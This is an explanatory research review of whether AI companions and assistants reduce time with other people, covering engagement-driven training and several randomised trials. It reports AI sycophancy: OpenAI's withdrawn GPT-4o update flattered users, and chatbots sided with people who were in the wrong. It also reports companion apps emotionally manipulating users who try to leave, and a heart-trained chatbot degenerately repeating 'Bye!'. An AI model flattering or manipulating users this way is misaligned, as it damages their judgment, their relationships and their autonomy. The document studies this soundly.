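Television could fill an evening, but a woman who wanted to talk about her divorce still had to call a friend. Facebook and Instagram let her have that conversation online, but she was still talking to a person. An AI companion can take that person's place. It might therefore compete with the close friendships that broadband seems to have left intact, as well as with the clubs that lost members in Britain and Java. This is a conjecture, but it gives researchers studying AI use a reason to ask people whom they confide in as well as how often they go out.

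This difference also affects what happens when people quit. Leaving Facebook frees up time but makes people lose touch with some friends, while giving up a companion frees up time without any loss of human contact. If the two products displaced equally many hours with other people, giving up the companion should therefore lead to a clearer increase in contact. The AI deactivation experiment mentioned above did find more social interaction.

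Students feel less pressure to join a companion app than to join TikTok, because chats with a companion are private and not something classmates do together. Companions could still create a trap like Ruth and Ben's, which the pricing method could reveal. Students would say how much money they would want to give up their companion if their friends kept theirs, and how much if their friends gave theirs up too. If companions keep friends apart, the second amount should be lower.

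Gallup found that young people who use AI companions are lonelier than others, just as heavy television viewers in West Germany were less satisfied with life. Most of the West German gap seems to have existed because of who chose to watch. Surveys of companion users could be misleading in the same way, so researchers need to start following people before they use companions.

Researchers will find it harder to study how AI companions affect whole communities, though. Mountains blocked television signals in some places and long copper wires slowed the internet in others, so researchers could measure the effect on everyone who lived there. A text chatbot needs very little bandwidth and works on any smartphone, so neighbouring towns usually get it at the same time. An experiment that gives AI companions to scattered individuals would miss most of the effect on their friends.

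None of these studies separates the effect of having a technology from the effect of tuning it to hold people's attention. West German commercial television comes closest, because its channels depended on advertising and so needed large audiences, while the public channels also had licence fees. People who gained access to the commercial channels watched more television and became more satisfied with their lives. This is a reason not to assume that a product built to attract attention must make its users unhappy. But the new channels also gave viewers more choice, so we can't attribute the result to the pursuit of audiences alone. With AI, researchers can separate the two effects by training the same model in different ways and comparing how the versions behave.

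## Does training for satisfaction or engagement make assistants seek attachment?

Training on users' ratings can make assistants warmer and more sycophantic, that is, more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Meta and OpenAI have seen signs of this in products with millions of users. It is less certain that such training makes assistants seek attachment, because the best experiment on attachment set the model's warmth directly instead of training it on ratings.

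### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose raters compare two replies to a message about a bad day at work. Both give the same advice, but one adds "I'm so glad you told me." If 55% of raters prefer the warmer reply, the reward model will score it about 0.2 higher.

Preference training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of the warmer reply by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between the two replies' scores and β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot used to write both replies equally often, d is 0.2, and β is 0.1, a common choice, the odds become e², or about 7.4 to 1. Training can therefore make the chatbot write the warmer reply 88% of the time without anyone wanting users to become attached, even though nearly half the raters preferred the other reply.

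Other training signals would favour different behaviour. Training on time spent chatting would favour any reply that makes the user write back, including a question she doesn't much want to answer. Training on return visits would favour whatever brings her back the next day, which could be good advice, habit or a sense that the chatbot misses her. Return visits are also technically harder to train on, because a user may get dozens of replies before deciding whether to return.

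### Meta's experiment with hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested one of these signals on real users. They trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot on the heart reactions that users leave on about one reply in 1,000. They used a million past replies to build a reward model that predicts hearts, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

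| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with weight 0 | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while its replies stayed about the same length. Ratings from ordinary users can therefore make a chatbot warmer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people use the chatbot as a companion.

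But the heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes repeated "Bye!" again and again, even to a user who was typing gibberish. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot had learned to end conversations, whereas a company tuning for time spent chatting would want to prolong them.

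Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who give hearts to replies tend to come back. New users whose share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%. This is only a correlation, since people who already like a chatbot will both give hearts and return. The trial compared the versions on hearts, so it doesn't establish that warmer replies bring people back.

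### Which companies use which signals

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of the signals that shape ChatGPT's behaviour. Before launching a new version, the company also tests it with a small group of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between paired replies and how they use the product.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. But people may also return because they are attached to a product, and return rates don't distinguish attachment from usefulness.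 Neither account establishes that OpenAI trains its models directly on return visits, and the company may use them only to choose between finished versions.

Less is known about other companies, and most makers of companion apps don't publish their training signals. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* reports that the makers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. Meta's paper describes test versions but doesn't establish that any became the standard chatbot.

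In 2025, the companion apps PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed advertisements, and all three sold premium extras, as did Replika and Character.AI. A user who stays longer sees more advertisements and has more chances to buy something. General-purpose assistants face similar pressure. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The new GPT-5 model wasn't connecting with users emotionally, and OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

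### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company was worried enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

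In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributes part of its model's sycophancy to a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and several other changes had each looked like an improvement, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

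Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user feedback. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

In Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a copy of the New York Times investigation, four employees said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye when it was trained on hearts, but here ratings and return visits both favoured the version that tried to prolong conversations.

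OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) described sycophancy as a problem across the industry and said fixing it would take substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

Sycophancy matters most for relationships when users ask for advice about other people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers had lost the vote. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

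They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour.

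In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. This may be partly because the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

In the live chats, participants nevertheless rated the endorsing chatbot's replies about 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that trained on ratings, or kept the version people said they would use again, would choose the chatbot that made apologies less likely.

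The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison chatbot wasn't neutral. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in their preprint that it had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may exist because this chatbot made people more contrite. The researchers measured intentions straight after the chat, so we don't know who later called the other person. If people do apologise less, that also harms someone who never used the chatbot, as it harmed Ben when Ruth stayed at home.

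Neither a friendly tone nor being told that a person had written the reply changed how participants judged the conflict. A company could therefore, in principle, keep an assistant friendly and remove the flattery, but in practice the two seem to go together. When Kirk and colleagues made a model more relationship-seeking, its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest.

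### Setting a model's warmth like a dose

Kirk and colleagues studied how relationship-seeking by AI affects people over time. They defined it as behaviour that invites a bond, such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. They used a steering vector to vary it precisely.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer to change how the model behaves:

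new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The team added the vector at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The number λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector is added. At 0, the model behaves as usual. At 1 it is intensely warm, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

The researchers fitted the vector using about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted it until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely.

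The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be warm because users can talk a model out of its instructions. In simulated chats where the user asked for a different manner, instructed models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than 0.25. In a check with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking but no less coherent as the steering strength (λ) rose.

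The main trial began with the 2,028 UK adults from the team's survey, who talked with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomly assigned half the participants to personal and emotional topics and half to debates about UK policy, and gave half of all participants a model that remembered earlier conversations. In a second study, 1,506 other people had one session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. The researchers randomized each person's λ but not which study they joined, so comparisons between one session and a month are less reliable than comparisons between λ values.

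### Liking fades, but wanting does not

Kirk and colleagues measured liking, the pleasure an experience gives, by asking participants after each chat how likeable and engaging the model was. Their main measure of wanting, the drive to seek the experience again, was "separation distress", or how sad participants felt each week that their conversations were over.

The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) with people who used a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). Differences are in points on a 100-point scale unless marked otherwise.

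| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, whole month | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by it | +10 |
| Separation distress | +6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD |
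| Social health after a month | 0.04 SD (not significant) |

The gap in engagingness closed as people tired of the warm models and grew to like the cold ones. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19.

Ratings from single, short conversations overstate lasting approval of the warm models, because nearly two-thirds of their 11-point lead disappears within a month. But the warm models were still ahead after 20 sessions, so a company that waited a month before asking users would probably still choose them, by a smaller margin.

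Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster among people using warmer models. But people felt less understood over time, especially by the warmer models. In a growing friendship, one would expect people to feel better understood as they become more attached.

However, most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily chats. Ordinary ChatGPT users don't face such a deadline, so the rise may partly be a reaction to the end of the study. The evidence that warmth increases attachment is stronger, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups that all faced the same deadline.

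At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. People who had talked to a warm model for a month were also more interested in future AI companionship, while a single session made no significant difference.

Kirk and colleagues also tracked liking and wanting in each person, and found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants. They treat this pattern as a possible sign of dependency. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was one more for every 11 people. The pattern does not establish that a person is dependent, because weekly ratings go up and down for many reasons and some people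 would fall into this group by chance.

Some companion users describe something similar. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 248,830 posts from Reddit communities about AI companions. One person was anxious whenever she couldn't talk to her AI boyfriend but felt bad during the chats because he wasn't real. People who post about such experiences are hardly typical, so we can't tell from the posts how common the experience is.

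### No benefit, and little harm

The warm models lifted people's mood a little more than the cold ones immediately after a chat, but this advantage shrank over the month. The warm models had no measurable effect on emotional health (combined questions about depression, anxiety and well-being) or social health (combined questions about loneliness and social ties). The estimates rule out an average benefit or harm of more than about 0.1 standard deviations.

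That counts against the idea that a warm assistant quickly damages most people's social lives. But the participants used the model for less than an hour a week, too little to displace many evenings with friends. An average can also hide harm to a few people.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the warmth of the model. People who talked about their feelings for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who debated policy. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that they missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm.

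### Too much warmth puts people off

Engagingness, attachment, friend-like feelings and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a λ of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, the warmest model. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort some people feel when a robot looks almost human.

A company that maximised ratings would choose a moderately warm model over the most effusive one. This wouldn't protect users from attachment, because people in this trial became most attached to the moderately warm model.

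Commercial models seem to be moving towards that level. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 the same 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 score each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 behaved like the steered Llama at a λ of 0.28, a little over halfway from its normal behaviour to the peak.

Training on ratings would produce such a trend, but so could other changes. Newer models are more capable, and their developers may have asked for a friendlier style. One AI system also did all the scoring, and the sample includes no models from 2026.

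### Companions that object to goodbyes

Some companion apps try to keep users who say they are leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each of six popular apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers checked whether the companion's reply was manipulative.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. In others, the companion demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

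The researchers then tested how well such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. They each got one of six replies and could then leave or keep talking.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average extra messages | Average extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.2 | 16 |
| It wants to say one more thing | 3.6 | 98 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 |
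| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.5 | 55 |
| It says the user is leaving too early | 1.0 | 43 |
| It says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 |

The needy reply was the least effective of the five manipulative ones. People kept writing because the hint about one more thing made them curious or because other replies made them angry, not out of guilt or enjoyment. In a sample of those who kept writing, 75% said again that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. Guilt might work better after a year with a companion than after 15 minutes.

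These tactics may drive users away in the long run. In another of the team's experiments, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially if the language was needy or coercive. Training a companion to maximise minutes of use might therefore make it clingier than training it to keep people using it for months.

### Is engagement tuning the cause?

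The audit is consistent with the theory that commercial incentives produce clingy companions, but doesn't prove it. Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose as well as its finances. Chai and PolyBuzz both show advertisements, but Chai gave less than a quarter as many manipulative replies. Users create many of the characters on Character.AI, so a character that grabs someone's arm may be following its creator's script.

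*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* proposes a framework that links possible causes to traits of companions, and those traits to harms such as lost autonomy or poorer human relationships. Commercial pressure and training for engagement are only two of the possible causes. Companions might also become clingy because of human writing in their training data, or because designers want them to seem believable.

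The framework covers four traits in detail:

- The relationship has no natural end.
- The companion can disappear when its maker discontinues the product.
- The companion shows high attachment anxiety.
- The companion makes its user feel protective.

Not all the features that encourage attachment depend on tuning. A companion can last indefinitely because it is software, regardless of how its maker trained it. One Replika user stopped chatting for a day because he was worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer log in. He might have felt the same about a companion whose maker had never measured engagement.

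The framework also defines harm by comparing a user's life with what it would be without the companion and with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison would isolate the effect of tuning. Kirk and colleagues came close to making this comparison by giving people the same model at different levels of warmth. The paper repeatedly describes the framework's causal links as hypotheses, and its examples include science fiction, so the framework is more useful as a list of things to test than as evidence.

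### Companies that train for pushback

Some makers say they are working against flattery. Alex Cardinell, the chief executive of Nomi, told Axios in 2026 that sycophancy was still the hardest problem in companion AI. Other companies are trying to train companions that tell users what they don't want to hear. OpenAI says less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, and in August 2025 it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. These efforts suggest that companies don't follow every signal that raises engagement, but stated aims aren't evidence of how the products behave.

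A companion that pushes back could also inspire more attachment. Sara Megan Kay told Axios that Jack, her AI husband, isn't afraid to tell her no, and that they enjoy talking through their disagreements. This seems to be part of why she likes his company. A maker could therefore remove the flattery, which would help users who ask about a quarrel with a friend, and still sell a companion that people find hard to leave.

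## What do experiments show about AI use and time with other people?

Two randomised trials from 2026 suggest that AI use somewhat reduces the time people spend with others. In France, adults asked to talk every day to an AI system about their lives became lonelier and ate more dinners alone. In the United States, ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people. Two earlier trials found no clear effect, but one was too small to detect a modest change and the other had no group that went without the chatbot. None of the four trials compared models trained for different goals, so they can't isolate the effect of engagement tuning.

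### A daily conversation in France

Stefano Puntoni, who worked with De Freitas on the short chatbot experiments, suggests in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* that AI could be part of the remedy for loneliness. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) tested a similar idea on French adults in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*. Osmonbekov puts the number of participants at 12,365.

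The researchers asked a randomly chosen half of the participants to have at least one short conversation a day with an AI system about their personal lives, for 28 days. This group could use any tool and talk for as long as they liked about their day, feelings, goals or worries. The other half carried on as usual. Everyone answered the same questions before and after.

By the end, the conversation group felt lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the comparison group. They also ate dinner alone more often and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated their AI conversations as pleasant, and more so than the comparison group rated theirs, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have judged the chats a success.

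The trial measured contact with other people more directly than a loneliness score does. In its *Questionnaire*, people reported how often in the past week they had eaten lunch alone, eaten dinner alone, and met friends or relatives from outside their household. The dinner count also reflects contact within the home, since it would include a husband who eats at his desk while his family is at the table. But these are counts of occasions, so a ten-minute coffee with a friend counts as much as a whole afternoon.

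### Did the results match the plan?

Before the trial began, the team published its analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, which set out opposing possibilities rather than a single prediction. The conversations might help people sort out their worries, or they might encourage people to dwell on them. People who coped better might see more of others, or people might find AI so convenient that they made less effort to see anyone. The results fit the pessimistic possibility in both cases.

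The researchers had stated both possibilities in advance, so it is hard to argue that they set out to find harm. They had also committed to correcting for testing many outcomes at once, which makes chance findings less likely. They recruited more than the 10,000 people they had planned.

The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and in a trial this large even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. The plan allowed for 20% of participants to drop out. If that happened, about 9,900 people finished, and a difference of 0.04 standard deviations would be statistically significant. If the number of dinners people eat alone each week has a standard deviation of 2.5, that difference is one extra dinner alone every ten weeks. The true effect may be much larger.

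The effect on people who talked to AI every day is probably larger than the average for their group. The main analysis compares everyone assigned to the conversation group with everyone in the comparison group, whether or not they followed the instructions. If 70% of the conversation group and 20% of the comparison group regularly had personal chats, the trial changed the behaviour of only half the people in the conversation group. An average effect of 0.04 SD across the group would then mean an average of 0.08 SD among those whose behaviour changed.

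The abstract describes the rise in emotional and social AI use as substantial, but the researchers didn't see the conversations and relied on participants' own counts of the days on which they had them. The comparison group also kept count, which may have given some of its members the idea of using AI this way.

Dropouts could also distort the results if, for example, people who enjoyed the chats and felt better were less likely to answer the second survey. In a pilot with 1,000 people, the two groups were equally likely to finish. For the main trial, the researchers planned to use a method called Lee bounds. If more people finished in one group, they would remove the surplus from that group, once from the top of the scores and once from the bottom, to see how far dropouts could have moved the result.

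### Was it the AI or the brooding?

The French trial changed two things at once, since the conversation group used AI more and also had to think about their personal lives every day for a month. Someone who spent ten minutes every evening writing about her worries in a notebook might also end up sadder and less inclined to go out.

A third group that kept a diary would have distinguished between the two explanations. The Canadian student trial that UBC describes had a journal group, which fared no better than the chatbot group, but those students wrote only one sentence a day, so they had little opportunity to brood.

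Fréget told Osmonbekov that in some cases an AI conversation may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person slightly less inclined to call somebody or have dinner with them. This would fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that people were less willing to apologise after a chatbot endorsed them. The French researchers asked people who had discussed a conflict with AI to rate how far it had taken their side, from 0 to 10. If people who gave high scores also saw less of their friends, that might be because they had the worst quarrels, not because the AI flattered them.

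The trial also included people who had never used AI, and the researchers gave them a short introductory video. Some of them may have found the daily chat a chore. The result is therefore a good guide to what would happen if a health service told the general public to confide in chatbots, but a poorer guide to the effect on people who open ChatGPT because they want to talk.

### Two weeks without AI

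The second trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, by Dora Zhao and colleagues at Stanford and two other universities, studied 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day.

Everyone installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device, so it could detect ChatGPT use on a phone. Someone who used Claude or Gemini on a phone could go undetected unless they admitted it in a survey.

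The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference in SD | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions, in the main surveys | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions each day, in daily reports | +0.15 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
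| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No, but the gap grew |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |

The gap in time spent socialising widened by about 0.02 SD a day. People seem to have needed time to make social plans again, so a trial of two or three days might have shown no difference. General mood and psychological well-being did not change significantly.

The American trial supports the French one because the two tested opposite changes in AI use and their results agree. People who added AI conversations became lonelier and spent less time with others, while people who gave up AI became less lonely and spent more time with others. A flaw in one design is unlikely to explain the result of the other. For instance, brooding over their personal lives can't explain why people spent more time with others after losing a tool they used mostly for work.

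### Asking each other for help

In the American trial, 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. One in five had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Most of these people were not using ChatGPT as a substitute friend, so displacement must have happened in some other way.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces people as a source of everyday help. Some participants who lost access to it asked a relative for a recipe or worked through ideas with a colleague. In Gui's terms, asking a colleague a question has more than one output. She gives the answer, and the two may also talk about her holiday, complain about the new boss or agree to have lunch. An assistant supplies only the answer. The two people then spend less time together, though neither decided to, and the colleague may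 never know that she would have been asked.

AI can also replace time that people would have spent together for reasons other than getting help. For example, a man who plans a family holiday with ChatGPT may not spend an evening planning it with his wife.

Without AI, the participants' social contact rose and their working time did not change measurably. Losing AI could have had the opposite effect on social contact if it had meant working longer and having less time for friends. The results cover hours worked and not how much people got done, so some participants may have worked as long as before and finished less.

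If this account is right, an assistant only has to be quick and usually correct to displace human contact, even if it isn't warm, flattering or hard to leave. The effect could also reach far more people than AI companionship does, since anyone who uses AI for recipes, spreadsheets or travel plans might now ask other people less.

The direct evidence for it is thin, though. After the two weeks, the researchers asked the group without AI how their social interactions had changed and sorted the answers by theme:

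| What people described | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Better social interactions | 41.5% |
| Little or no change | 42.3% |
| Worse or mixed interactions | 8.8% |
| Seeking more interaction with others | 18.8% |
| More free time or fewer distractions | 9.2% |
| Being more present in conversations | 8.5% |
| Turning to people instead of AI | 7.7% |

An answer could contain more than one theme. Only 7.7%, about 20 of the 263 people who finished in that group, mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others may have done so without noticing, since few people keep track of whom they ask for small things like a recipe. But more people described seeking company in general, and some put their devices down more often.

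Who benefited gives the explanation some indirect support. The amount people used AI each day made no difference to how much they gained from giving it up. If AI displaced people only by taking up hours, the heaviest daily users should have gained the most. Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, perhaps because they had lost the habit of asking others. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to AI.

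Getting fewer questions can also be a relief. A programmer whom three colleagues interrupt every morning may be glad that they now ask Claude. She loses some contact with them, but she may not have valued it. The trial did not record how people felt about being asked for help.

### How firm is the American result?

The drop in loneliness is small and uncertain. The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. Judging by the reported p-value of 0.028, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The researchers named two main outcomes in advance, loneliness and mood, but didn't correct for testing both. The simplest correction would double the p-value to 0.056, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

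The evidence for the increase in contact is a little stronger, because the increase appeared in both the main surveys and the daily reports, and the survey result remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It also fits the Facebook experiment, in which people who left the site saw more of their friends and family.

The researchers also departed from their registered plan, which was to compare only the first and last surveys. Their main analysis used all five, which makes better use of the data. The planned comparison gave estimates of similar size and direction.

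Dropouts are a bigger problem. In the two-week group, 86% finished the last survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Payment may explain the gap, since people could earn $80 for two weeks without AI but only $5.71 for one day. Matching the completion rates would mean removing about 36 people from the two-week group. If those 36 were its least lonely members, the group's average loneliness would rise by about 0.25 SD, more than cancelling the benefit. That is an extreme assumption, and the estimates barely changed when the researchers gave more weight to finishers who resembled the dropouts. But this adjustment works only if the recorded characteristics account for why people left.

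About 19% of the people in the two-week group who finished the trial used AI at some point when they weren't supposed to, so the effect of giving it up completely may be somewhat larger. The trial included only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week, and those most dependent on it probably refused.

Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who spent two weeks without AI may have felt they ought to report a richer social life. The comparison group's one-day break was meant to reduce this bias by having both groups take part in a "deactivation". The flat results for mood are also evidence against the bias, because participants who wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported feeling happier as well.

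Two weeks after AI access returned, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. The researchers used a different method for this comparison and had answers from only 442 people, so the effect didn't necessarily grow. People in that group said they now used AI less than the others, but the records shared by 326 people showed no significant difference in ChatGPT use between the groups.

A lasting improvement could mean that participants revived some relationships and kept them going. Consistent with this, the researchers estimated in an exploratory analysis that part of the reduction in loneliness came through more time socialising and greater satisfaction with it after the first week. But they randomised who gave up AI, not who socialised more, so some people may have gone out more because they were starting to feel less lonely for another reason.

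### Heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran an earlier trial with 981 people, who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness or on time with other people.

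People who chose to use the chatbot for longer were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more problematic use of it. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, stress that these associations were small.

The trial randomly assigned which version people got, but not how long they talked. It found no difference between the versions. Its worrying finding, that people who talked longer were lonelier, is no better than a survey at separating cause from effect. For example, a man whose girlfriend has just left him may chat for an hour a day and score high on loneliness even if the chatbot does him no harm.

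Across all nine groups, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. We would expect this if ChatGPT eased loneliness while replacing company, but because every group used it, the changes could equally have come from the time of year or from taking part in a study.

The Star's *Generative AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI also carried out an automated analysis of almost 40 million conversations, and that loneliness and dependency increase with the number of interactions. So many conversations allow a more precise estimate of such a pattern, but they don't show whether more interaction causes loneliness and dependency or the reverse.

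### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano recruited 183 people online and randomly assigned them to either chat with Replika, a dedicated companion app, or play New York Times word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The 155 who finished did their task an average of 6.6 days a week, which the researchers checked with time-stamped screenshots.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, satisfaction with their social lives, or whether they thought the activity had helped or harmed their relationships. Replika was also not especially hard to give up. Four weeks later, 40 of the 65 word-game players who answered a follow-up survey said they had continued the activity after the study, compared with 14 of 65 Replika users.

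With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.45 SD or larger. Detecting a change of 0.10 SD, like the one in the American trial, would have required roughly 3,100 people. The result is good evidence against a large effect from ten minutes a day but doesn't contradict the two trials from 2026.

The comparison with word games also rules out detecting one way a companion could displace people, which is by taking up time. Both groups spent ten minutes a day alone with a screen. If those minutes would otherwise have gone to a phone call with a friend, both groups would have lost the call, and the loss wouldn't appear as a difference between them. The researchers chose the games to isolate what is special about a companion, so the trial can't show how a companion affects someone's free time. They also didn't count meetings or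 hours with others, but used a scale that measures how people feel about their friendships and social activities.

After one and two weeks, Replika users did report a stronger desire for company than the players, at about 1.9 compared with 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people, which would be encouraging if it led users to contact their friends. But participants rated statements such as "I want or need company right now", and people whose need for company was unmet would also agree with those.

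People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their social health scores were no more likely to have changed. They may have noticed a real benefit that the scale missed, or they may have liked the chatbot and credited it for things that were going well anyway.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues with 149 people, 89 of whom were encouraged to talk to a general-purpose assistant every day about social and emotional matters. Their attachment to the chatbot grew, but so did their stated preference for spending time with other people. The French trial had a similar design but a contrasting result. The two findings are compatible, because someone can want more company and still eat alone more often.

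### Why the four trials differ

| | Fréget and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | OpenAI and MIT | Guingrich and Graziano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What chance decided | Daily personal AI conversations or life as usual | 14 days without AI or one | Type of voice or text, and topic | Replika or word games |
| Who took part | 12,365 French adults, including non-users | 625 daily ChatGPT users in the US | 981 people | 183 people recruited online |
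| Length | 28 days | 14 days | 28 days | 21 days |
| Contact with others | Meals alone and meetings, by count | People met and time socialising | Self-reported socialising | Not counted |
| Loneliness | Rose with AI | Fell without AI | No effect of assignment | No detectable effect |

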